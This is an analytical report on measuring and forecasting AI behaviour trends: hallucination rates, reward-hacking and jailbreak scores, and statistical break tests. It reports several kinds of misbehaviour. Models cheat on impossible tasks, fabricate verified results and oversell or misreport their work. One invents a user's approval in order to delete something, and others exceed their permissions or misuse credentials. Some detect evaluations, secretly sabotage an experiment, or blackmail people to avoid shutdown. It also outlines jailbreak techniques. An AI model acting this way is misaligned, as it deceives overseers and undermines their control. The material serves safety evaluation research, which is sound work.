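For its 2026 models, OpenAI measured hallucination on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the smaller improvement to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

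Suppose, for example, that an older model makes 10 claims per response and each has a 5% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, 40% of its responses contain at least one. A newer model lowers the chance to 4% but makes 12 claims per response, so 39% of its responses contain an error. Its claims are clearly more reliable, but a user who needs an entirely correct response has gained almost nothing. A behavior series would show a large improvement if it tracked the share of claims that are false, but hardly any if it tracked the share of responses with an error.

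OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated user-flagged errors significantly less often. These comparisons may overstate the newer models' gains, since the test conversations were chosen because older models made mistakes in them. Still, the measured changes after GPT-5 are all improvements. But they come from a different test, so a forecaster can't combine them with the SimpleQA scores in one series.

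### What AA-Omniscience measures

A longer comparison needs one test that covers many developers. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced such a test in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory and may decline. The test defines its hallucination rate as:

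hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This is the bluffing measure again, so a very knowledgeable model can have a terrible rate.

GPT-5.5, for example, had the highest accuracy on the test in April 2026, 57%, according to Artificial Analysis, but its hallucination rate was reportedly 86%. If both figures describe the same setting, GPT-5.5 did not answer 43 of every 100 questions correctly, and it gave a wrong answer to 37 of those 43.

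Current hallucination rates vary widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate, with 68% of questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 46, so it gets about 22% wrong and has a hallucination rate of about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Another Gemini 4 model, Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on the list, at 4%.

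Two developers released reasoning models in the same year, and one model was about six times as likely as the other to make up an answer when it didn't have the right one. This difference is strong evidence that reasoning training doesn't set a fixed level of hallucination.

The record-low rate would make a poor trend line, however. In April 2026 the lowest rate was 17%, for a reasoning version of Grok 4.20. By June it was 1%, but Artificial Analysis recorded that rate for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model running without reasoning, and the next-lowest rate was 12%. A model can reach 1% by declining to answer almost every question. Kalai and colleagues had made a related point, that identifying its limits can be easier for a small model. A model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little Māori has to estimate whether its answer is likely to be right.

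The test also changed in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published a month earlier, reports a net score of 57 for Mythos 5.1. The two products use the same network, but Fable has stricter safeguards. A forecaster who combined Anthropic's 57 with Artificial Analysis's 46 would see an 11-point decline in a single model. The new question set probably explains much of the difference, and Fable's safeguards, which pass some requests to older models, may explain some of it.

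Anthropic's results also show that a fall in hallucination can partly reverse. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer fewer questions than Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. o3 had also given more right and more wrong answers than o1. How often models abstain seems to go up and down from one release to the next, probably because developers are still adjusting it.

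Leaderboards now give them some reason to adjust it upward. In Artificial Analysis's main index, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%, according to Raschka. For a model that gets half the questions right, gets a tenth wrong and declines the rest, guessing on one more question raises the index score only if the guess has more than about a 56% chance of being right. If only accuracy counted, any guess could raise the score and none could lower it.

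The evidence after o3 suggests that a permanent rise in hallucination is less likely than a temporary departure from the trend or a series of shifts in both directions. Forecasters can use the old slope again if the departure was temporary, but there may be no stable slope if hallucination rates shift with each developer's decisions about when models should decline to answer.

### Anthropic's reward-hacking scores

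The record for reward hacking is harder to follow because Anthropic's measures changed as its models did. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it described the behavior without giving a rate. The two Claude 4.5 models in Thaman's benchmark had exploit rates of zero on the standard tasks, which all had honest solutions. In April 2026, Anthropic reported tests in which no honest solution existed. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these exploit rates:

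| Impossible task | Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Claude Mythos Preview (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No added instruction | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| Coding | Told not to hack | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Neutral | 24.0 | 13.3 |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Told not to hack | 31.6 | 3.8 |

Impossible tasks avoid part of the ability problem described earlier. Even a stronger model can't solve them honestly, so it has to fail or cheat.

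Mythos Preview cheated less than Opus 4.6 in all four conditions, and on the coding problems it cheated less than every earlier model. The decline seems to be continuing, but cheating is still common. Mythos Preview cheated on more than a third of impossible problems, and Opus 4.6 cheated more often on the computer tasks when it was told not to.

The size of the decline is also uncertain. All four coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, so they could come from as few as 40 attempts each. In that case, the fall from 45.0% to 37.5% would be a difference of three attempts, which could easily be chance.

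The rise from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 to 45% for Opus 4.6 more likely comes from the change from solvable to impossible tasks than from a change in the models.

By September, Anthropic was emphasizing a third measure, how often models cheat successfully in their reinforcement learning environments. Mythos 5.1's rate was at or near the lowest of any recent model. The measure is useful to Anthropic, but it is poor for tracking behavior across models because the training environments can change from one model to the next. A lower rate might mean that the model cheats less or that the environments have fewer flaws.

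Anthropic also reports that several computer-use tasks in training accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and that related reward hacking then appeared in environments outside the training set. Small experiments had demonstrated the same mechanism, and it now appeared in one of the most capable commercial models, a year and a half after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic audited all of its computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from future training runs.

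Not every measure fell steadily. When the answer to a coding task had leaked into the working files, Claude Opus 5, released in July, was more likely than earlier models to use it without telling the user. The next model, Mythos 5.1, did so significantly less often than Opus 5 and about as often as the earlier models.

### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI's models had a longer reversal in 2026. The company tests a new model by having it continue from points in recorded coding-agent sessions by its own staff, then using another model to look for misconduct. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly all of the misconduct was minor. Three months later, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took serious actions, meaning ones that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

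OpenAI had also seen GPT-5.6 Sol cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. In one case, the model edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue. When challenged, it found that the script had been given the target value. OpenAI suspects that part of the increase in this behavior comes from the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, which its staff use heavily. But in simulated ChatGPT conversations, the model misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

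In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many flags for higher-severity misconduct with GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as with GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags cover much more than reward hacking, including deleted data and unauthorized use of credentials, so their number is not a rate of reward hacking. Still, this measure of misconduct rose and then fell within six months, in models that all had reasoning training.

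### Training against known faults

A rate can fall because a model has lost a general tendency or because it has learned how to behave in situations like the test. GPT-5 gives some evidence about which happened. OpenAI had found that o3 sometimes claimed to have finished tasks it hadn't. It therefore put gpt-5-thinking in situations where it could not succeed, such as coding without network access, browsing with broken tools, or answering questions about an image that was missing. It rewarded the model for admitting the problem. The OpenAI card then compares the two models:

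| Test | o3 (%) | gpt-5-thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deception about coding work | 47 | 17 |
| Deception when browsing tools are broken | 61 | 11 |
| Deception about a missing image | 87 | 9 |
| Failure to abstain on AbstentionBench | 56 | 47 |

On the first three tests, which closely resemble the training situations, the rate fell by 64% to 90%. AbstentionBench, built by outside researchers, covers a wider range of questions that a model should decline, and failures there fell by only 16%. This is consistent with the training working best on situations similar to its own, although AbstentionBench may also be harder to improve on.

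Anthropic tries to limit this problem by not reusing prompts, tools or detailed scenarios from training in its alignment tests, except where it says otherwise. Many of the tests also cover behavior that the training doesn't directly target. Both practices make it less likely that a model has learned the test. But a company that repeatedly tests its models, studies the failures and trains the next version may still select for good scores without reusing any questions.

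A perfect score should be read with the same caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permissions in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

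### Models that recognize a test

Models may also behave well because they detect that they are being tested. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a response will be graded, rewarded or monitored. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests. It did so especially often on impossible coding tasks, which are among the best tests of reward hacking.

If models recognize tests more often, measures of their behavior, such as the exploit rate, could rise or fall. OpenAI points out that a model might behave carefully because it expects a grader, or carelessly because it thinks nothing in the environment is real.

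Realistic tests reduce the problem but have not removed it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated coding environment to test Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5. In AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, the models could not reliably tell ordinary tasks in this environment from real ones, but they could reliably identify alignment tests when asked, because the tasks themselves revealed that they were tests. AISI did not find that any of the three sabotaged research. Its results don't show that the models were pretending, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted and act on it.

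In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a fictional AI laboratory, where it objected to an experiment and secretly sabotaged it in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 runs, the model mentioned that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Suspecting a test evidently did not prevent sabotage here, although 20 runs are too few to measure how suspicion affected the sabotage rate.

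The concern is greater for Astra. The publication Transformer calls the model remarkably aware of being evaluated and argues that it might be behaving well in order to pass. The simulation based on real coding work is somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI detected very little metagaming when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol with simulations of this kind. The halving of serious flags is therefore more informative than the 0% on the new test. But a model can recognize a test without writing that down, and Anthropic found signs of this when it examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.1.

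### New situations

Anthropic had reported substantial progress on earlier scenarios in which models blackmailed people to avoid a shutdown, so Lynch and colleagues wrote new scenarios to look for failures outside the known tests. They ran these on models from six developers. Besides the sabotage, they found models that helped a user conceal fraud, mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened next, and coached people to disclose confidential information.

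None of this is reward hacking in the sense of exploiting a flawed check. The researchers also warn against using the frequencies to rank the models. They adapted the scenarios to some of the models while looking for failures, and ran each model only 20 times. A model that never sabotaged the experiment in 20 runs could still have a true sabotage rate of up to 16%. The study is better evidence that good results on known scenarios don't carry over to every new one.

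Models might also behave differently in groups, which a test of single agents would not reveal. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit of Mythos 5.1 has limited coverage of both groups of agents and very long tasks.

### Redwood's experience with Claude

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports the most misbehavior on long, difficult tasks. It draws mainly on its author's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. These models often oversold their results, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks that ran for a long time unsupervised, they commonly cheated and did not make this clear in their reports. A second copy of the model, asked to review the work, sometimes accepted the misleading account.

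The author found the models much more misaligned than expected from Anthropic's system cards. The author suggests this was partly because Redwood's tasks were unusual, and partly because Anthropic may have relied too heavily on its own metrics and its staff's experience. Commercial incentives to understate problems might explain some of the rest.

Redwood's account is one user's experience and contains no exploit rate, so it can't be plotted next to Anthropic's scores. The author also says these problems would probably be less common when a user interacts constantly with a model on ordinary software tasks. Even so, the post broadly fits the measurements. Opus 4.5 never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks but sometimes did on the hard ones, and Anthropic's test found Opus 4.6 cheating on 45% of impossible coding problems. Cheating seems to become common when a model can't solve a task honestly,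 and Redwood was giving the models work near the limit of their abilities.

Some of the developers' lowest figures also leave out what Redwood complains about. Anthropic found Claude Fable 5.1 circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the internal responses it monitored. In one case, the model needed a user's approval to delete something and supplied a quotation the user had never written. Circumventing restrictions is more serious than overstating progress, but much rarer. OpenAI rates most overclaiming as low severity, so a model with a low rate of serious misconduct could still regularly exaggerate its success.

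Redwood's author attributes the problem to reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade, where a model can earn a reward by appearing to succeed. If that is right, checkable rewards are only part of the cause. Developers could fix every flawed programming test and still teach models to oversell their work on research or writing, where no test can determine whether the work is good.

More recent models have improved on some of these points. The author already found Opus 4.6 significantly better than Opus 4.5 at finishing its work, and Anthropic's audit found that Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than previous models. The author sees about a 70% chance that the problems will be greatly reduced by April 2027, and about a 45% chance that they will be almost gone. Those forecasts apply to tasks as difficult for future models as Redwood's were for Opus 4.6.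 The author thinks similar misconduct is very likely to persist on work that even experts struggle to judge.

On a fixed set of tasks, the exploit rate may keep falling simply because newer models can solve more of the tasks honestly. But people will give those models harder work, where cheating may be as common as before. To predict behavior in use, a forecaster would also need to measure the exploit rate on tasks that get harder as the models improve.

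## Can the change be dated and separated from other changes?

To use the switch D, forecasters have to decide when it turns on and to separate the effect of reasoning training from everything else that changed at about the same time. Researchers have tried to do this with measures of capability, which have far more data points than most behavior series.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the closest precedent, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). The group fitted eight curves to four measures of capability and found strong evidence on three of the measures that progress had sped up with the arrival of reasoning models.

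### Eight curves and four measures

One of the measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The other measures are METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

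The simplest of the eight curves Epoch tried is one straight line through all the models. Another is a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. This is the trend equation with D marking a kind of training, and it allows both a level shift and a slope change. A third is a line that can bend once, at whatever date fits best. The other five are smooth curves that speed up gradually, such as an exponential. They matter because progress can accelerate without any break.

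A more flexible curve usually fits past data better, even if it is useless for prediction. Epoch therefore judged the curves by their forecasts, using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to only the earliest models, used it to predict the later ones and recorded the errors, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

The ECI scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026 illustrate the first two steps for the single straight line. Five models set records between March 2023 and June 2024, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best-fitting line through their scores rises by 2.3 points per year. It predicts a record of 129.2 when o1-mini came out in September 2024 and 129.8 when developers got access to the full o1 that December. The actual scores were 136.6 and 142.7, so the typical error (the root mean square) is 10.5 points. Adding o1-mini to the data makes the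 line steeper, but it still predicts only 133.2 for o1, which is 9.5 points too low. The procedure repeats these steps to the end of the data and selects the curve with the lowest average error. Epoch mainly compared errors over the six months following each fit.

The separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several of the smooth curves also predicted individual measures well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that the trend broke at a particular point.

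Companies may release models more often in some periods than in others, which can make steady progress look like an acceleration. Epoch therefore also ran the analysis on daily values interpolated between releases, and its main conclusions held. A series of behavior measurements would need the same check.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, since a single straight line predicted its scores best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break in the trend.

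The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results as rewards. This fits the idea that reasoning training caused the acceleration. It also means a forecaster can't assume the same break in trends in model behavior, because developers don't give models checkable rewards for hallucinating less about obscure people the way they do for solving equations.

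### How large is the break?

In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models and another to 10 record-setting models without reasoning. The reasoning line rises by 14 ECI points per year and the other by 6. The lines are 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. In the trend equation, d would be 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate, and g would be about 8 points per year.

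The jump is better supported than the slope change. The non-reasoning slope of 6 points per year depends heavily on GPT-4, the first model in that series. GPT-4 scored so high that the record barely rose for almost a year after its release. Without GPT-4, the line through the other nine models rises by about 11 points per year, and the reasoning line is only 1.3 times as steep, instead of 2.2 times. The jump hardly changes, at about 5 points.

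One reason to keep GPT-4 is that leaving out the slow year would make earlier progress look faster than it was. But a forecaster who started the series in February 2024 instead of March 2023 would reach a very different conclusion about g. Behavior series often start even later, because researchers wrote many of the tests after the first reasoning models came out.

Pairs of models with the same base provide further evidence for the jump, because newer pretraining can't account for the gap between them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.6 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which came out less than a month earlier. Epoch's lines were about 7.5 points apart at the time. Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, and the one that reasons at length scored 5.7 points higher than the other.

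### Three changes in the same few months

These pairs still differ in more than one way. Epoch AI warns that its division into reasoning and non-reasoning models is not perfectly clean because several related changes came within a few months. Developers began using more computing power for each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning after pretraining, and their models began writing out reasoning before answering. Epoch's trend lines measure the combined effect of all three changes.

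A company choosing a model may only need to know the combined effect of these changes. But someone forecasting the behavior of a model with an unusual combination of them needs to know which change matters, and this may differ between behaviors. For example, longer reasoning led GPT-5-mini to take more shortcuts, while two Claude models cheated at least as often with reasoning switched off, which suggests that training is the more likely cause. A single yes-or-no variable for "reasoning model" would treat these two cases as the same.

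### Was the break before o1-preview?

If reasoning models caused the acceleration, it should not have started before they existed. But an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, using data through December 2025, put the break in the ECI on 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The 90% interval ran from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, entirely before o1-preview's release.

Epoch searched for the date instead of choosing it in advance. It took the 17 models that had set a record, tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitted two connected line segments for each date, and kept the date with the smallest squared errors. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points per year at that date. The two-segment model also scored better than a single line on standard measures that penalize extra parameters.

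This method can't represent a jump, because Epoch required the two segments to meet. That weakness could explain the early date. Suppose the lines from Epoch's September 2026 analysis are right, and capability jumped by 4.7 points in September 2024 and then climbed faster. Extended backward, the steeper line meets the shallower one in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A method that forces the segments to meet will therefore tend to date the break too early whenever the real change includes an upward jump.

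One data point may also have the wrong date. The earlier data list Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a May 2024 release date, so it held the record for almost four months. The newer data split this model into a May version that scored 127.2 and a September version that scored 132.7. The high score therefore probably belongs to the September version, and dating it to May would tend to make the estimated break earlier.

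Despite these problems, some of the acceleration seems to have come before o1-preview. In the newer data, the record rose by only 0.3 points in the year before Claude 3 Opus came out in February 2024, then by 3.5 points in less than four months, with models that nobody marketed as reasoning models. But GPT-4's early lead may have hidden the usual rate of progress, in which case the later jump was not an acceleration.

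A separate reanalysis of METR's time horizons found a similar date. It also fitted a line with one bend, and repeated the fit thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time. The median break was in late April 2024 (2024.31), with a 5th percentile at the start of 2023 (2023.00) and a 95th percentile around the middle of May 2024 (2024.36). Half of the fits put the break between late February and early May 2024, but a few put it more than a year earlier because of which models were left out.

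When the same analyst instead drew separate lines for models with and without a chain of thought, the result looked like good evidence that reasoning was responsible. Epoch dated the acceleration in METR's series to October 2024, the month after o1-preview was released. Estimates for the same measure therefore fall both before and after the release, depending on the data and the method.

### Reinforcement learning before reasoning models

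If developers were already rewarding models for correct code before they released any reasoning models, an early date for the change would be easier to reconcile with reasoning training. The main candidate for such early training is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. It was unusually good at software tasks. According to the METR figures that Epoch AI compiled, it had a time horizon of 19 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for Claude 3 Opus four months earlier. The October 2024 version reached 30 minutes, compared with 22 for o1-preview, although the uncertainty ranges for those two models overlap considerably.

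This explanation is plausible because checkable rewards don't require a long visible chain of thought. A company could reward a chatbot for code that passes tests and still sell it as an ordinary chatbot. If some companies did this before o1-preview, its release marks when customers could first see the method, and D should turn on earlier for some developers than for others.

Outsiders don't know how Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Better code data or more careful pretraining could also have made it good at programming. The explanation is too flexible to be very convincing on its own, since someone could attribute almost any early acceleration to a company's secret training.

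Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behavior provides a partial check, because if rewards for passing tests had already shaped the model, we might expect it to cheat more than other chatbots. METR found a few cases of reward hacking by the October version, but in Thaman's benchmark it cheated about as rarely as GPT-4o and much less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic may have used too little of this training to produce much cheating, or its tests may have been hard to exploit. Either way, cheating by Anthropic's models seems to have risen later than their programming ability, so a break date taken from capability trends would be wrong for cheating.

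### GPT-4.5 as a comparison

We can also test a model that came out after the supposed break but did not have reasoning training, such as GPT-4.5. If scores changed for reasons tied to the date, such as all developers having better data by 2025, GPT-4.5 should resemble o1. If they changed because of reasoning training, it should resemble GPT-4o.

On capability, GPT-4.5 stayed close to the older line. Its ECI score was 137.6, while Epoch AI's reasoning line was at 143.8 on the day GPT-4.5 was released, and the lower end of the line's 90% interval was 140.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days earlier, scored 141.8. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model without reasoning, came out in April 2025 and scored 137.5, about 8 points below the reasoning line.

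Later record holders can't provide this comparison. Epoch treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, which is wrong for GPT-4.1. The error doesn't affect Epoch's trend because GPT-4.1 set no record, but it reflects how few leading models without reasoning remained. From March 2025 onward, a trend line for reasoning models and one for recent models would go through the same points.

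For behavior, OpenAI ran GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 on the same tests. Higher scores are better on all of them, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (known jailbreak techniques) | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| Difficult set of harmful requests | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Answering harmless requests that include images | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Bias questions with a clear answer | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
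| Math tutor told to withhold the answer | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Following the developer's instructions over the user's | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Jailbreaks written by human testers | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusal to produce harmful content. StrongReject applies many known jailbreak techniques to each forbidden question and scores the model only on the 10% that work best against it. A model that resists 18 of 20 techniques but fully complies under the other two would score 0. This deliberately harsh scoring helps explain why StrongReject separates the models so clearly while the human-written jailbreaks don't.

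The StrongReject gain tracks the training method rather than the release date. GPT-4.5 scored slightly below GPT-4o, even though it was OpenAI's largest model and came out more than two months after o1's system card. Size doesn't explain o1's advantage either. In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI (2025) reported scores of 0.72 for o1-mini and 0.73 for o3-mini, both small reasoning models.

On PersonQA, by contrast, GPT-4.5 hallucinated at about the same rate as o1, so larger-scale pretraining can produce about the same improvement as whatever OpenAI did to o1. A forecaster who saw only GPT-4o and o1 would have credited reasoning training in both cases, but would have been justified only in the earlier one.

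The tutor test, in which a user tries to trick the model into revealing the solution to a problem, gives mixed evidence. GPT-4.5 got about 70% of the way from GPT-4o's score to o1's. OpenAI had used supervised examples to teach GPT-4.5 to put a developer's instructions above a user's. After publishing the o1 results, OpenAI also gave GPT-4o this kind of training and reported that its score had risen from 0.33 to 0.62. On direct conflicts between developer and user instructions, GPT-4o rose from 0.68 to 0.78 and caught up with o1. Much of the apparent advantage of reasoning models on these tests therefore came from training that OpenAI could also give to ordinary chatbots.

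Even on the bias questions, the effect of reasoning training is less clear than it looks in the table. GPT-4.5 stayed near GPT-4o, which suggests that reasoning training helped o1, but a high score clearly didn't require it. OpenAI had found that GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model without reasoning, scored 0.91, almost the same as o1.

### Limits of the comparison

GPT-4.5 differs from GPT-4o in more than its date, because OpenAI trained it partly on data derived from smaller models. If any of those were reasoning models, GPT-4.5 could have learned some of their behavior by imitation, as the OLMo checkpoint may have done. That would make it less useful as a comparison where it matches o1, as on PersonQA. This matters less on StrongReject, where GPT-4.5 evidently didn't pick up much of that behavior.

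Scores for the "before" model, GPT-4o, also changed, most likely because OpenAI kept updating it. In OpenAI's system cards, GPT-4o scored 0.71 on the difficult set of harmful requests in December 2024, 0.80 in January 2025 and 0.83 in February. o1's published score stayed at 0.92, so the gap between the two models shrank by more than half. The estimated effect of reasoning training on this test therefore depends on which month's GPT-4o score a forecaster uses as the baseline.

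The StrongReject scores don't form one series either. In the o3 system card, OpenAI revised o1's score from 0.87 to 0.97 after switching from scoring the most effective attacks to reporting the share of all outputs that were not unsafe. It gave o3 the same 0.97. Comparing o1's old score with o3's new one would show a rise of 10 points, although OpenAI found the two models about equally robust.

The size of the gain also depends on who is attacking. Before releasing o3-mini, OpenAI let people try to jailbreak a nearly final version in an online arena run by the security company Gray Swan. On average, attackers succeeded 3.6% of the time against o3-mini, 3.7% against o1-mini, 4.0% against GPT-4o and 1.9% against o1. The two small reasoning models scored about twice as high as GPT-4o on StrongReject, but people in the arena, who could invent new attacks, succeeded against them almost as often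 as against GPT-4o. A forecaster might therefore find a clear break in one jailbreak series and almost none in another.

### Deliberative alignment

Even where the gain follows the method, a part of the method other than reasoning training may have produced it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a separate safety procedure in which the company taught its o-series models the text of its safety rules and trained them to reason about those rules before answering.

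The procedure starts with a model that can already reason but has not been trained on safety-related data. Researchers give a reasoning model prompts and the relevant rules, and it writes chains of thought that refer to those rules. A reward model with access to the rules filters out the poor responses. The researchers then remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so it has to learn the rules instead of reading them each time. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score its answers.

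The last stage resembles RLHF more than reasoning training because the safety reward comes from a model's judgment rather than a fixed check. Deliberative alignment also required OpenAI to reformat its refusal policies and generate new safety data. The rise from 0.37 to 0.87 on StrongReject therefore combines the effects of reasoning training, longer thinking and a new safety program.

The effects of reasoning and safety training probably depend on each other. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help evading the police and disguises the request with a simple cipher. o1 decodes the message in its chain of thought, recognizes the trick, compares the request with its rules and refuses. A model that had learned the rules but couldn't reason at length might have failed to decode the message, while one that could decode it but had never learned the rules might have helped. Comparing o1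 with the same model before its safety training would help separate the two effects.

Experiments on open models suggest that learning to reason can make a model less safe if no safety training follows. After training on harmless mathematics or programming data, several reasoning models used their reasoning to justify bypassing their safeguards. For example, a model asked how to steal credit card information might assume that the user was a security professional testing a store's defenses, although the prompt gave no hint of this. Many of these models learned to reason by imitating examples, so the finding may not apply fully to reinforcement learning.

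Adding safety training can reverse the effect. STAR-1 is a set of examples in which a model reasons about safety policies, much like the examples in OpenAI's procedure. Fine-tuning reasoning models on it improved their safety by an average of 40% across four benchmarks, with only about a 1% loss in reasoning ability. *Beyond SFT* (2025) used reinforcement learning aimed at safety and produced a model that was safer than both the original reasoning model and one fine-tuned on STAR-1 in nearly every category of harm. All of these models could already reason at length, so the differences between them must come from the safety training.

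For a jailbreak series, D should therefore mark when a developer started this kind of safety training. OpenAI started it when it introduced its first reasoning models, but another company could release a reasoning model without it. A forecaster relying on OpenAI's series would then greatly overestimate that model's resistance to jailbreaks.

In a joint exercise with Anthropic in the summer of 2025, OpenAI tested models from both companies and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak with StrongReject's techniques than o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). GPT-4.1 came out seven months after o1-preview, so its result, like GPT-4.5's, supports the conclusion that a later release date alone doesn't bring the improvement.

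However, reasoning before the answer was not always necessary. On the tutor test, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did much better than Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. Sonnet may have kept the benefit of its reasoning training even with reasoning off, or Anthropic may have trained it to follow instructions in some other way.

OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios designed to elicit scheming, such as breaking a promise not to use a restricted tool. It ran each one 100 times per model and found no consistent difference between models with and without reasoning. For both companies, the highest and lowest rates of scheming came from reasoning models. Most of the scenarios were written to elicit scheming from OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. Even so, knowing whether a model had reasoning training would do little to predict its score on this test.

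## What a break test can show with so few releases

Epoch AI fitted its two capability lines to 23 record-setting models. The main PersonQA series has five models, only two of which lack reasoning training. With so few points, some standard tests for a structural break can hardly detect one, and others find breaks that don't exist.

### The Chow test on five models

A forecaster who already knows where the break should be can use the Chow test. Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, set out how to check whether additional observations belong to the same regression as earlier ones. The test compares how far the scores lie from one line with how far they lie from two. For each version, the forecaster squares every miss and adds up the squares, which gives the sum of squared errors (SSE). Two lines always fit at least as well as one because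 they have more coefficients, so the question is whether they fit better than chance would explain. The lecture slides by Hansen (2012), *Structural Breaks*, give the formula:

F = [(SSE for one line − SSE for two lines) / k] / [SSE for two lines / (n − m)]

Here k is the number of coefficients that may change, n is the number of models, and m is the number of coefficients in the two-line version. Each line has an intercept and a slope, so k is 2 and m is 4.

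The table applies this to OpenAI's published PersonQA hallucination rates, with separate lines for models with and without reasoning training. Months count from May 2024.

| Model | Reasoning training | Month | Rate (%) | One line (%) | Separate lines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0 | 30 | 25.7 | 30.0 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 4 | 23 | 25.3 | 20.2 |
| o1 | Yes | 7 | 20 | 24.9 | 24.8 |
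| GPT-4.5 | No | 9 | 19 | 24.7 | 19.0 |
| o3 | Yes | 11 | 33 | 24.4 | 30.9 |

The SSE is 152.9 for one line and 35.1 for two, so F = (117.8 / 2) / (35.1 / 1) = 1.7. F would have to exceed 199.5 to reject the single line at the usual 5% level. If all five models lay on one line apart from random scatter, an F of at least 1.7 would occur 48% of the time.

The threshold is so high because fitting four coefficients to five models leaves only one spare observation for estimating the scatter. The line for models without reasoning training is fitted to just two points, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, so it passes exactly through both and contributes nothing to that estimate. The estimate therefore depends entirely on how far the three reasoning models deviate from a straight line.

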